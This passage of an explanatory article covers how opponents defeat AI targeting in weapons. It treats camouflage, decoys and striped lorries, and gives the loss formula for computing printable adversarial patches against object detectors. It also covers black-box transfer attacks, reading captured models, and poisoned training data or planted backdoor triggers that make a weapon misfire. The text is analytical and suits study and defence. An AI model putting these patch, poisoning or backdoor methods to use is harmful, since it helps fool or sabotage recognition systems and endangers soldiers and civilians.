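# Enemy countermeasures against military AI and the decision to deploy

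## How autonomous targeting works and where an opponent can interfere

Armed forces increasingly use machine learning to find targets in sensor data and steer weapons on to them. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer. Opposing forces respond much as they did to radar and heat-seeking missiles, by hiding, setting out dummies and jamming signals, but they can also try to corrupt the examples. Any such step that makes a system fail or perform worse is a countermeasure. The side that fields the system is the deployer, and the side that tries to deceive or degrade it is the opponent. A commander deciding whether to use a system has to judge how it will perform against countermeasures that the opponent may not yet have shown. That judgement starts with understanding how the weapon selects its targets.

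### Who picks the target

Weapons that home in on targets by themselves are much older than machine learning. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work traces them to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo used from May 1943 that steered towards the sound of German submarines. US policy classifies these weapons by who picks the target, regardless of how advanced the software is.

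The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person watches and can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific target group, that an operator has selected. A target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model. A missile launched at one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile with the same camera and code launched to hit any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

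Work's examples show how the types differ. With the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, a person chose a group of vehicles and the bomb released 40 small munitions, each of which found its own armoured vehicle within the group. The bomb counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of 1979, was anchored to the sea floor, ignored surface ships, and was built to release a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It was autonomous because nobody had chosen that submarine. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have automatic modes that a crew supervises and can switch off. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the types to the popular phrases: a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. It adds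 that international talks have produced no agreed definition.

AI that only advises falls outside all of these categories. It combines sensor feeds and proposes targets, and a person then orders a separate weapon to strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from another Washington think tank, argues that this distinction is eroding and that the definition should cover targeting software as well as the munition. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says revised US targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year, so the 2023 wording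 may not last.

Most systems flying today are at the less autonomous end of the range. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine, but one strike by a small piloted drone still takes three to six people, and most drones fail if they lose their radio link. The CSIS paper is inconsistent about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded it from end to end, with Russia's V2U drone the closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first, narrower statement is safer to rely on.

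### One engagement, from sensor to attack

"Kill chain" and "engagement chain" are military terms for the steps from first sensing to attack. In a hypothetical example, a military sends a loitering munition to attack tanks along a stretch of road. A loitering munition is a small, warhead-carrying aircraft that circles until it finds a target.

The munition first has to reach the area it will search. If it steers by satellite navigation, the opponent can jam the signal with noise so that the receiver loses it, or spoof it by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Jamming leaves the munition without a position. Spoofing can be worse for the deployer, because the munition may search the wrong road while reporting no fault. The opponent can also jam or spoof the radio link to the operator.

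The weapon's camera turns light into a grid of numbers. Other weapons use infrared sensors, which detect heat, or radar, which detects radio echoes. At this stage, an opponent can change the target's appearance with nets and coatings, change its surroundings with smoke, wrecks and decoys (objects or signals made to pass for real targets), or disrupt the sensor itself with glare or electronic noise.

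A recognition model then searches each image and scores every candidate object, say between 0 and 1, on how strongly it matches what the model learned to find. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked the model's scores against what the objects really were, in conditions like those of the battle. An opponent will try to make the conditions different. The software drops every object that scores below a threshold the deployer has set.

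The software then gives each remaining object a class label, such as tank, lorry or bus. Many current models produce the score and the label in one pass, but either can be wrong on its own. The software may correctly detect a bus, for example, but label it a tank. Older autonomous weapons compared each object with a library of approved target signatures and held fire if nothing matched. A learned model instead uses patterns drawn from training images, and its mistakes can look bizarre. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of countermeasures against military AI, the law-of-war researcher Kwik (2024) compares such a model with a human observer, who is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard than on a sunny day. The model might cope with the heaviest snow but fail because of a bumper sticker. An opponent can interfere with this step long before the battle by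 slipping corrupted examples into the training data. Kwik argues that military developers are vulnerable to this because good military images are scarce and developers take shortcuts. The Pentagon, for instance, has used gig workers to label data for drones.

Next the software joins detections from successive images into a track, a record of one object over time. Commonly, a track counts only if the software has detected the object in several recent images, which filters out momentary errors. A stationary decoy that looks convincing in every image passes this filter easily. An opponent can also break a track by using smoke or cover, or by driving close to similar vehicles so that the software confuses them.

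The final step is the attack, within any limits of area and time the deployer has set. If a person supervises it, the opponent can try to deceive that person too. The opponent can cut the video, overwhelm the operator with false alarms, or supply a convincing false picture. Kwik imagines a remote supervisor who is misled by such a picture and approves a strike on the deployer's own compound.

Each step works only with what the previous step passed on, which limits the errors that human review can catch. A supervisor who sees a bus labelled as a tank can call off the attack, but cannot correct the model's failure to detect a tank, because that tank never appears on the screen.

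### The threshold and its two errors

A false negative is a real target that the system fails to recognise. A false positive is something else that it takes for a target. The threshold trades one for the other. Suppose the road holds 20 tanks and 180 other objects, such as tractors, lorries and wrecks, and that the model's scores give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Tanks accepted as targets | Tanks missed (false negatives) | Other objects accepted (false positives) | Share of accepted objects that are tanks |
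|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 27 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 9 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 86% |

No threshold eliminates both missed tanks and tractors mistaken for tanks, because some tractors score higher than some tanks. A deployer fighting in open desert might accept a threshold of 0.3, but even 0.8 could be too low near a town.

If the opponent uses nets that cut every tank's score by 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 catches only the tanks that used to score 0.8 or more, which is 12 instead of 17. To catch the same 17 again, the deployer would have to lower the threshold to 0.2, and then at least 27 other objects would pass as well. Hiding tanks can therefore push the deployer towards shooting at the wrong things, as well as causing it to miss tanks.

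Decoys do a different kind of damage, because they add false targets. If an opponent adds 20 decoys that score exactly as tanks do, a system with a threshold of 0.5 accepts 17 tanks, 17 decoys and 9 other objects, so only 40 per cent of its targets are real. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases that share only to 46 per cent, because the system rejects decoys at the same rate as tanks.

A wider search also produces more false positives, even without countermeasures. If the munition covers ten times the ground, with the same 20 tanks but 1,800 other objects, the threshold of 0.5 yields 90 false positives and 17 correctly identified tanks. According to CNAS, the United States successfully tested LOCAAS, a munition meant to search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it, because defence leaders feared unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects the commander did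 not mean to attack), especially as the search grew wider or longer.

### What the opponent may want

Kwik sorts countermeasures by what the opponent hopes to gain. The simplest aim is to hide, which he calls a false negative strategy. For example, soldiers might wear a fabric pattern that keeps the model from detecting them as people. The opponent usually does not care how the software labels its troops as long as the label is not "soldier", and without access to the system it often cannot find out which label they receive. Sometimes, though, the opponent needs the system to make a specific error. If a weapon holds fire when it counts too many civilians near a target, the opponent could try to make it detect dozens who are not there.

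The opponent's other aims involve making the weapon fire on the wrong target. In a *military false positive*, the opponent wants the system to attack the deployer's own forces, for instance by making it classify the deployer's tanks as hostile. In a *civilian false positive*, the opponent wants the system to harm civilians, which can break morale, turn local people against the deployer, or cause such an outcry that the deployer has to withdraw a whole fleet of otherwise sound weapons. In an *agnostic false positive*, the opponent wants shots to go astray and doesn't care whether they hit a bus or a tree. Kwik compares this to the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian districts by mistake. The British presumably wanted the bombs to miss their military targets and did not want homes destroyed. These differences in intent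 matter in deciding who is legally responsible for the harm.

Finally, with *random drop*, the opponent tries to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. Although this is a poor way to get a specific result, it is effective at making the deployer lose faith in the system and withdraw it.

An opponent can cause some error more easily than a specific one, and Kwik suggests that hiding one's own troops while also turning the weapon on its owner may require a backdoor, a trigger planted in the model during training. On that reasoning, a deployer should expect opponents to hide, waste its fire or degrade the weapon's general performance more often than they turn the weapon against it. But the typology comes from reasoning about incentives, and most of its examples are hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often anyone has tried each aim or succeeded. It is also hard to apply after an attack,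 because a deployer whose munition has hit a bus cannot easily tell whether the opponent wanted the bus hit, wanted the shot wasted, or had nothing to do with it.

### The Chinese army's "counter-AI" scheme

The clearest published plan for countering an enemy's AI comes from China. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a November 2025 Defense One article, describes the plan, which the Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published that May. The plan divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once.

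Troops attack the data by feeding in junk or corrupted examples and by changing how vehicles appear to sensors, using coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar profile, heat profile and engine vibration. They attack the algorithms with inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points and make it search fruitlessly. To attack computing power, they can strike data centres and communication links, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's processors use up their capacity on useless signals. Kwik's study has no real counterpart to these attacks on computing power, as it concentrates on deceiving the model rather than overloading the machines that run it.

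In February, PLA Daily (2020) urged the army to build up its own advantages in data, computing power and algorithms, the three things the newspaper later proposed attacking. An article of 7 May in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data, and listed this among the risks of using AI in war. A year later, PLA Daily (2021) cited the Normandy landings, for which the Allies flew twice as many reconnaissance aircraft over Calais as over Normandy and dropped twice as many tons of bombs around Calais as on the real landing area. The article predicted that this kind of data deception would be used against machines as well as people.

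Chinese units also rehearse this kind of deception. Defense One reports that in one night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, the Red side scattered decoy guns and imitation unit signatures across the range. The Blue side, which used AI to help with targeting, fired on them and gave away its own positions, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The account relies on the winning commander's explanation and does not separate software errors from errors by Blue's officers. It is good evidence that the army practises such deception, but weak evidence of how well it would work against another country's systems.

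The same planners expect opponents to use such countermeasures against them. An air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, and in April 2025 PLA Daily called for deception scenarios in simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule their own AI. *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article by 張 on Chinese wargaming in Taiwan's navy journal, recommends that the Taiwanese navy develop polluted data and tactical lures to defeat the mainland's military AI.

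## Camouflage and decoys

Armies hid guns under nets and set out wooden dummies long before machine learning existed. Camouflage causes false negatives in a recognition model, and decoys cause false positives.

### Hiding from cameras, heat sensors and radar

An ordinary camera records reflected sunlight. A tank stands out in a field because its colour, edges and shadow differ from the grass, and a learned model relies on such differences to detect it. Paint and nets reduce these differences, which lowers the model's detection score.

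A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that every object gives off, so it needs no sunlight. The energy radiated rises with the fourth power of the object's absolute temperature. If a tank's engine cover is at 57°C (330 kelvin) and the ground around it is at 17°C (290 kelvin), each square metre of the cover radiates about 68 per cent more energy than a square metre of ground with a similar surface. Green paint barely changes this. To hide the heat, the opponent has to screen the warm metal with something close to the background's temperature, or give the metal a surface that radiates poorly. A screen over a running engine may not work for long, because the engine heats it too.

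Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echo. The echo's strength depends on the object's size, shape and material, which engineers combine into one figure, the radar cross-section. The echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads on the way there and again on the way back. The maximum range at which a radar can detect an object therefore varies with the fourth root of the cross-section. A coating that cuts the echo to a tenth still leaves 56 per cent of the original detection range, and halving the range requires cutting the echo to a sixteenth. On land, an opponent may gain more by parking vehicles among trees and buildings, whose echoes clutter the radar picture.

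Each sensor responds to a different physical property, so a cover that works in one band can fail in another. Thin cloth hides a tank from a camera but lets radio waves through to the steel underneath. Bare metal foil radiates little heat, so it can look cool to a thermal camera, but it reflects radar strongly. Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and many green paints do not, so a vehicle that blends into a hedge to the naked eye can look dark against it to a near-infrared camera. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, describes hyperspectral sensors, which record hundreds of narrow bands and can identify what a surface is made of, although they are still experimental and too expensive for widespread use on drones.

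Manufacturers now sell camouflage for several bands of the spectrum at once. Defense One reports that a Chinese company, Huaqin Technology, markets a product to hide radar, infrared and visual signatures together, though this is a sales claim and not a test result. A detection rate is also hard to interpret unless the deployer knows which sensor it applies to, since a net that hides a target from a daylight camera may not hide it from a thermal one.

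### Striped lorries and tyres on bombers

Camouflage can lower a learned model's score by making a target look unfamiliar, even if the target is easy to see. In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published pictures of Russian military lorries painted in bold black and white stripes that any person would notice. In *Zebra Trucks*, RFE/RL asked two engineers why the paint might work against AI-assisted drones. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, said that a pattern missing from a model's training images would affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, said the stripes push the lorry "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the images the model learned from.

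Making the model more tolerant is risky because, as De Cubber pointed out, a model trained on military buses might then apply that label to school buses. Retraining is safer, but Humphreys estimated that it would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. They may already be doing so, as one later picture shows a lorry covered in swirls. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, also says that any one pattern will probably help only for a while, because common patterns end up in the training data.

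Ukrainian experts, however, consider the striped paint practically pointless, according to the news agency UNIAN. They argue that the "dazzle" paint of the First World War was meant to disrupt optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships, and that machine vision works on entirely different principles. This is a good reason to ignore the naval precedent, but it does not address Humphreys's argument, which is about training images.

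A more serious objection is that drones attacking the striped vehicles may not use the software the stripes are supposed to confuse. According to Infobae, people still fly most combat drones remotely. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which expects the paint to have little effect on a human operator, who might not even notice it through a thermal camera. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) adds that the stripes make a lorry more conspicuous to human observers.

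The stripes are reportedly meant to counter the Hornet, a US-made drone. RFE/RL describes an attack in which software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then dives on it by itself. Stripes could keep the software from flagging a lorry, which would matter particularly if one operator is watching several drones and looks only at what the software highlights. They would matter less once the operator had picked out the lorry by eye, unless the steering software also has to recognise it as a lorry.

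None of these accounts compares detection rates for striped and plain lorries. Vesti.bg cites a monitoring group, Tochnyi, that located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Nobody can tell from that count whether stripes helped without knowing how many lorries of each kind were on the roads. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. He gave no specifics, and Brave1 has an interest in making the drones look hard to beat.

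The tyres that Russia laid on its bombers are an earlier case with similar gaps in the evidence. The War Zone's *russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* describes satellite images from 2023 of at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, all with tyres across the upper fuselage and some along the wings as well. The tyres appeared just after news that Ukraine had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. The missile reportedly carries an infrared seeker, and seekers of this type compare what they detect with stored images. The timing suggested that Russia wanted to prevent a match, though some observers thought the tyres were physical protection against drones.

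The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres in a public discussion of AI. She called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" and said that they make it difficult for many computer vision models to identify a plane from above. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this as official confirmation of the purpose, although her quoted words are more limited. She did not say that any missile had missed a bomber because of the tyres, so Libertad Digital overstates her remark when it says that US officials confirmed an effect on Ukrainian cruise missiles. Her remark supports the general point that simple clutter can disrupt image recognition, but it does not show how well tyres work against an infrared seeker.

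### How decoys dilute an attack

The damage that decoys do to an attack can be calculated. Suppose an area holds *r* real targets and *n* decoys, and the system accepts each real target with probability *d* and each decoy with probability *f*. On average it accepts *r·d* real targets and *n·f* decoys. If it fires once at every object it accepts, and every shot hits the object it was fired at, then:

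share of shots that hit real targets = r·d / (r·d + n·f)

The formula leaves out tractors and other things that are neither targets nor decoys. Including them would lower the share further. The table applies the formula to an invented case with 20 missile launchers and 60 decoys.

| Situation | d | f | Launchers accepted | Decoys accepted | Share of shots on launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing decoys | 0.9 | 0.6 | 18 | 36 | 33% |
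| Unconvincing decoys | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| Convincing decoys, launchers under camouflage | 0.45 | 0.6 | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Unconvincing decoys, launchers under camouflage | 0.45 | 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 60% |

With convincing decoys, only one shot in three hits a launcher, even though the system finds 90 per cent of the launchers. Cutting *f* from 0.6 to 0.1 would raise that share to three in four. Improving *d* would help very little, because a system that found every launcher would still put only 36 per cent of its shots on real ones.

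The odds that an accepted target is real equal the number of real targets accepted divided by the number of decoys accepted, or (r/n) × (d/f). If the opponent doubles the number of decoys, the deployer has to halve *f* to keep the same odds. In this example, the system would have to reject about 29 of every 30 decoys for nine in ten shots to be aimed at launchers. Even when *f* is only 0.1, an opponent with 180 decoys reduces the share of shots aimed at launchers to half.

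The last two rows show the benefit of combining decoys with camouflage. Hiding the launchers halves *d* and leaves *f* unchanged, so decoys make up a larger share of what the system accepts.

The value of *f* depends on the sensor as much as on the decoy. Robitaille notes that decoys that look right often don't give off a convincing heat pattern, and that radar with automatic recognition software can tell some of them from real equipment by their echoes. An inflatable launcher might therefore have an *f* of 0.6 for a daylight camera and 0.1 for a thermal one. The bomber silhouettes that Russia has painted on the tarmac at Engels-2 can at best imitate an aircraft's shape from above. The US Air Force's chief of staff, General David Allvin, told a think-tank audience in 2024 that nobody would mistake an inflatable F-35 for the real aircraft. He said a decoy also has to imitate signatures and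 patterns of activity, because advanced algorithms would immediately discount a crude one.

An opponent may also use one sensor to check what another has found. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Russian and Chinese forces locate a command post by its radio emissions, then send a drone to confirm the site before firing artillery. A decoy that passes the first check can fail the second, so Dolan, a US Army captain, argues that it has to match the real post's radio, visual and heat signatures. Matching all three makes a decoy more expensive.

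### What a wasted shot costs

Each shot at a decoy uses up one of the deployer's munitions and may destroy the decoy. Suppose a munition costs $100,000 and a decoy $30,000. In the first row of the table, the deployer fires three munitions for every launcher hit. The two wasted munitions cost the deployer $200,000, and the opponent loses two decoys worth $60,000. If a munition costs only $6,000, the two wasted shots cost $12,000, a fifth of what the opponent paid for the decoys.

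Robitaille puts conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000 each, while RFE/RL reports a price of $6,000 for a Hornet drone and Vesti.bg about $4,600. At those prices, a drone costs less than the decoy it destroys. But Robitaille also cites a broader rule that a decoy should cost less than the equipment it imitates and take less effort to set up than the enemy needs to find or destroy it. By that standard, a €30,000 decoy that saves a launcher worth millions is worth its price even if a cheap drone destroys it.

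The supply of munitions can matter more than price. A deployer that has only 18 munitions and fires them at random at accepted objects would hit an average of six launchers in the first row of the table and 13 or 14 in the second.

The cost gap between decoys and the weapons fired at them is widest in air defence. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones that Russia launches alongside its armed Shaheds. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a device that returns a strong radar echo, so a small foam or wooden drone looks enough like a Shahed for defenders to treat it as a threat. Maurin puts the price of these decoys below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile. Defenders can't easily ignore doubtful objects, because one of them may be armed. Ukraine has instead built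 cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, which costs less than many of the decoys it might destroy.

Maurin has a commercial interest here, having founded a decoy company, Fog Defence, after serving at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, but is open about the limits of the evidence. The article's example of successful deception is a fake radio call that drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker, which shows an effect on people, not on automated classifiers. Maurin describes the effect on classifiers as a proposal rather than an observed result. Under this proposal, a decoy either creates a false picture or at least uses up analysts' attention and processing capacity before they reject it. Maurin also accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples of a fake will recognise it.

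### Decoys in exercises and in war

In the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, the Blue side wasted ammunition on Red's decoys, but it lost more by giving away the positions of its own guns. The formula omits this second loss. Blue's strike appeared to succeed, with smoke rising from the supposed batteries, until exercise control called a halt and revealed the losses. Defense One does not give the number of decoys or shots, so *f* cannot be calculated from the exercise.

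A US Army brigade has used the same trick, which fooled armies long before they had AI. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that the brigade, part of the 10th Mountain Division, set out inflatable guns and transmitted false radio signals, and that its opponents gave away their positions by attacking the decoys.

Older trials mainly tested camouflage and decoys against human observers. A 1999 US Army manual quoted by Robitaille summarises several studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and concealment greatly reduced attacks on the correct targets, particularly when combined with decoys. In a 1987 NATO exercise, a decoy designed for several spectral bands deceived a helicopter pilot at 200 metres. Robitaille also reports the Chinese army's claim that decoys can raise the survivability of troops and equipment by up to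 40 per cent, but does not explain how the army arrived at that figure.

Serbian forces used decoys against NATO aircraft in the Kosovo war of 1999, including inflatable bridges. According to Robitaille, the Serbs put some of these bridges where there were no roads, which made them less credible. A human analyst can notice that no road leads to a bridge, but a model that scores only the patch of image containing the bridge would miss that clue, however well it recognised bridges. The war is also a standard example of the danger of counting kills from the air, because NATO's wartime claims of tanks and guns destroyed far exceeded the wrecks that investigators later found. Decoys are one possible reason, but Serbian troops could also have towed damaged vehicles away before anyone counted them.

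In Ukraine, decoys regularly draw fire, but the best-documented cases involve human operators. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026), a Croatian newspaper report, describes a strike in January 2026 by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, on what looked like an F-16 at an airfield about 200 kilometres behind the front. It was a mock-up with sagging wings and a wrongly shaped air intake, and Rubicon itself admitted hitting a fake. The report describes the drone as a first-person-view model, which a pilot steers by video. The strike shows that a crude copy can attract an attack deep behind the front, but it isn't evidence of an error by recognition software.

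Another case resembles the third row of the table. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) reports that Russian troops leave a dummy launcher in plain view and hide working weapons nearby. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source and may find the dummy first. In one variation, the Russians disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing and hid the working tank in a separate, much better camouflaged shelter. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade, which described the tactic, had seen through it, so these examples show what the Russians intended but not how often the tactic works.

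The clearest attempt to lure AI-guided drones came in November 2026. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Moscow Times, describes pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, placed along supply roads to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN thinks they are probably meant to lure the Hornet-2, which Russian military bloggers say can identify targets by itself, but it also says there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. To measure *f* for such a drone, its makers would need to know how many mannequins it had seen and how many it had accepted, which pictures of roadside mannequins don't show.

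### When a lure sends the weapon somewhere else

A weapon that rejects or flies past a decoy may still be searching for a target. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles, which find ships by radar, at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers Hermes and Invincible. The fleet launched chaff, clouds of reflective strips that produce false radar echoes. The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying supplies for the fleet, probably happened because the missiles kept searching after they rejected or flew past the chaff.

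The following April a member of parliament asked how the missiles aimed at Hermes had been deflected. In the reply, recorded in Hansard (1983), the minister did not accept that they had been aimed at Hermes in particular. He said they had failed to acquire a warship and had locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area. He listed chaff among the standard protective measures but did not say it had caused the failure.

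*Atlantic Conveyor*, an account on a private website, suggests that the missiles flew towards a false target near the frigate Ambuscade, discarded it, and searched again. The Atlantic Conveyor was then turning and almost side-on to them, so it would have produced a larger radar echo than Hermes, which was bow-on. This fits the official answer, but it is a reconstruction and not a record from the missiles' seekers. Either way, the defences that may have saved the warships did not protect a merchant ship within the missiles' reach. An autonomous weapon that discards a decoy over land could similarly go on to hit a civilian vehicle, such as a bus.

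In the second case, a defensive weapon fired at a friendly ship's chaff. In February 1991, the American battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces ashore. One of its escorts, the frigate USS Jarrett, carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, a British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a likely missile. The Missouri launched chaff, which fell between it and the Jarrett. The Jarrett's crew had set the Phalanx to engage automatically. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its 20 mm rounds hit the Missouri.

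Accounts differ on when the incident happened. Fandom's wiki article *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* places it during a real attack at 4.52 that morning, when Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. The War Zone's account is more careful because it separates that attack from a false alarm in the afternoon and places the Phalanx burst during the false alarm, but neither account is an official investigation. In The War Zone's version, no missile was in the air and no enemy was trying to deceive the gun. A deployer therefore has to check how its automatic weapons respond to its own side's countermeasures as well as the enemy's.

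## Computed patterns and poisoned training data

Whoever painted stripes on the Russian lorries had to guess what would confuse a drone's software. An opponent with a copy of the recognition model or a similar one can instead use a computer to search for a marking that lowers the model's score. Researchers call the result an adversarial pattern, or an adversarial patch if it covers only part of an object. An opponent can also poison the model much earlier by corrupting the examples it learns from.

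### How a computer finds the pattern

A recognition model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by working out how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce them, and repeating this many times. An opponent can use the same procedure against the model by keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the colours of a pattern, a little at a time, to lower the model's scores.

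Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used this method to hide cars from an overhead camera. They pasted a block of random colours into photographs of cars, ran a detection model on each photograph, and let the computer improve the colours step by step. A number called the loss measures how far a pattern still is from what the opponent wants. With the averaging written out, the loss for a pattern P is:

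L(P) = average over x and t of [ max S(x, t(P)) ] + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Here x is a photograph, t is a random change to the pattern's appearance, and S is the set of detection scores the model produces for the photograph with the altered pattern added. The computer searches for the pattern with the smallest loss.

The first term hides the car by penalising the highest score the detector gives any box in the picture. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one car, and a single box above the threshold is enough to reveal it.

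NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour that a printer can reproduce. Without this penalty, the pattern might depend on a vivid green that exists only on a screen. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Speckled patterns have a high total variation, and a distant camera blurs them into a flat colour. The weights δ and γ set how much these two penalties matter relative to hiding the car. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight on total variation, the smoothness penalty. With no smoothness penalty, their pattern cut detection scores by 33 per cent on screen. A moderate penalty raised the cut to 81 per cent, and a very heavy one reduced it to 47 per cent because the pattern became almost a single colour.

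Averaging helps the pattern work in conditions that the opponent can't control. Du and colleagues randomly changed the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast. Suppose one pattern lowers a car's score to 0.1 from directly above but leaves it at 0.8 from two other angles, while a second pattern gives 0.4 from all three. The first averages 0.57 and the second 0.4, so the procedure keeps the second, which stays below a threshold of 0.5 from all three angles.

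Making a pattern robust in this way also weakens it, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found using simulated aerial pictures in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. A pattern tailored to one picture made the model miss 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. A single pattern designed to work for every vehicle, height and position made it miss only 6.5 per cent of them. Pictures in which a small sticker makes a whole vehicle vanish may therefore show tailored patterns, which would be of little use against a drone that keeps moving.

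### What the opponent has to know

In a white-box attack, the opponent knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the opponent knows nothing about the model, so it trains a substitute, computes a pattern against the substitute, and relies on the pattern also working on the real model, which researchers call transfer.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple model to sort photographs 32 pixels square into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. Before any attack, it was right 73 per cent of the time.

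| What the opponent knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the least informed attack left the model barely better than chance. But this is an old test on a small model, and its conditions helped the attacker. The attack altered every pixel of a digital image, which nobody can do with paint. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the black-box attack worked so well because the photographs are very uniform, which makes any substitute model end up much like the original.

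Later tests on detectors show a much wider spread. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, computed clothing patterns against one detector and then tried them on seven others, all on screen. A pattern computed against Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that model in 93 per cent of cases and from the other seven in 40 to 96 per cent. A pattern computed against YOLOv8 succeeded in 67 per cent of cases against that model and in 14 to 79 per cent against the others. An opponent who doesn't know which model a drone carries can't tell where in such a range its pattern's success rate will fall.

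A captured weapon could give the opponent access to the model. A munition that recognises targets on board has to carry its model with it, and some munitions will crash or fail to explode on the opponent's side of the front. If the opponent's engineers can read the stored parameters, they can mount a white-box attack. If they can only get the recovered computer to run, they can still show it pictures and record what it detects, which lets them test patterns on the real model instead of a substitute. Every other weapon with the same version of the model is then exposed too. Du and colleagues give reverse-engineering as one reason for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Another is that the detector may come from published software.

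Zhang and colleagues tested the precaution of training several models on separate shares of the data, fielding one, and replacing it if its parameters are stolen. The spare models were weaker because each had learned from fewer examples. With the data split three ways, accuracy under a black-box attack, in which the opponent has not stolen the parameters, fell to between 10 and 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. They recommend the precaution only where a white-box attack is likely, which could apply to a drone that regularly comes down intact behind enemy lines.

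### Printed patterns on real vehicles

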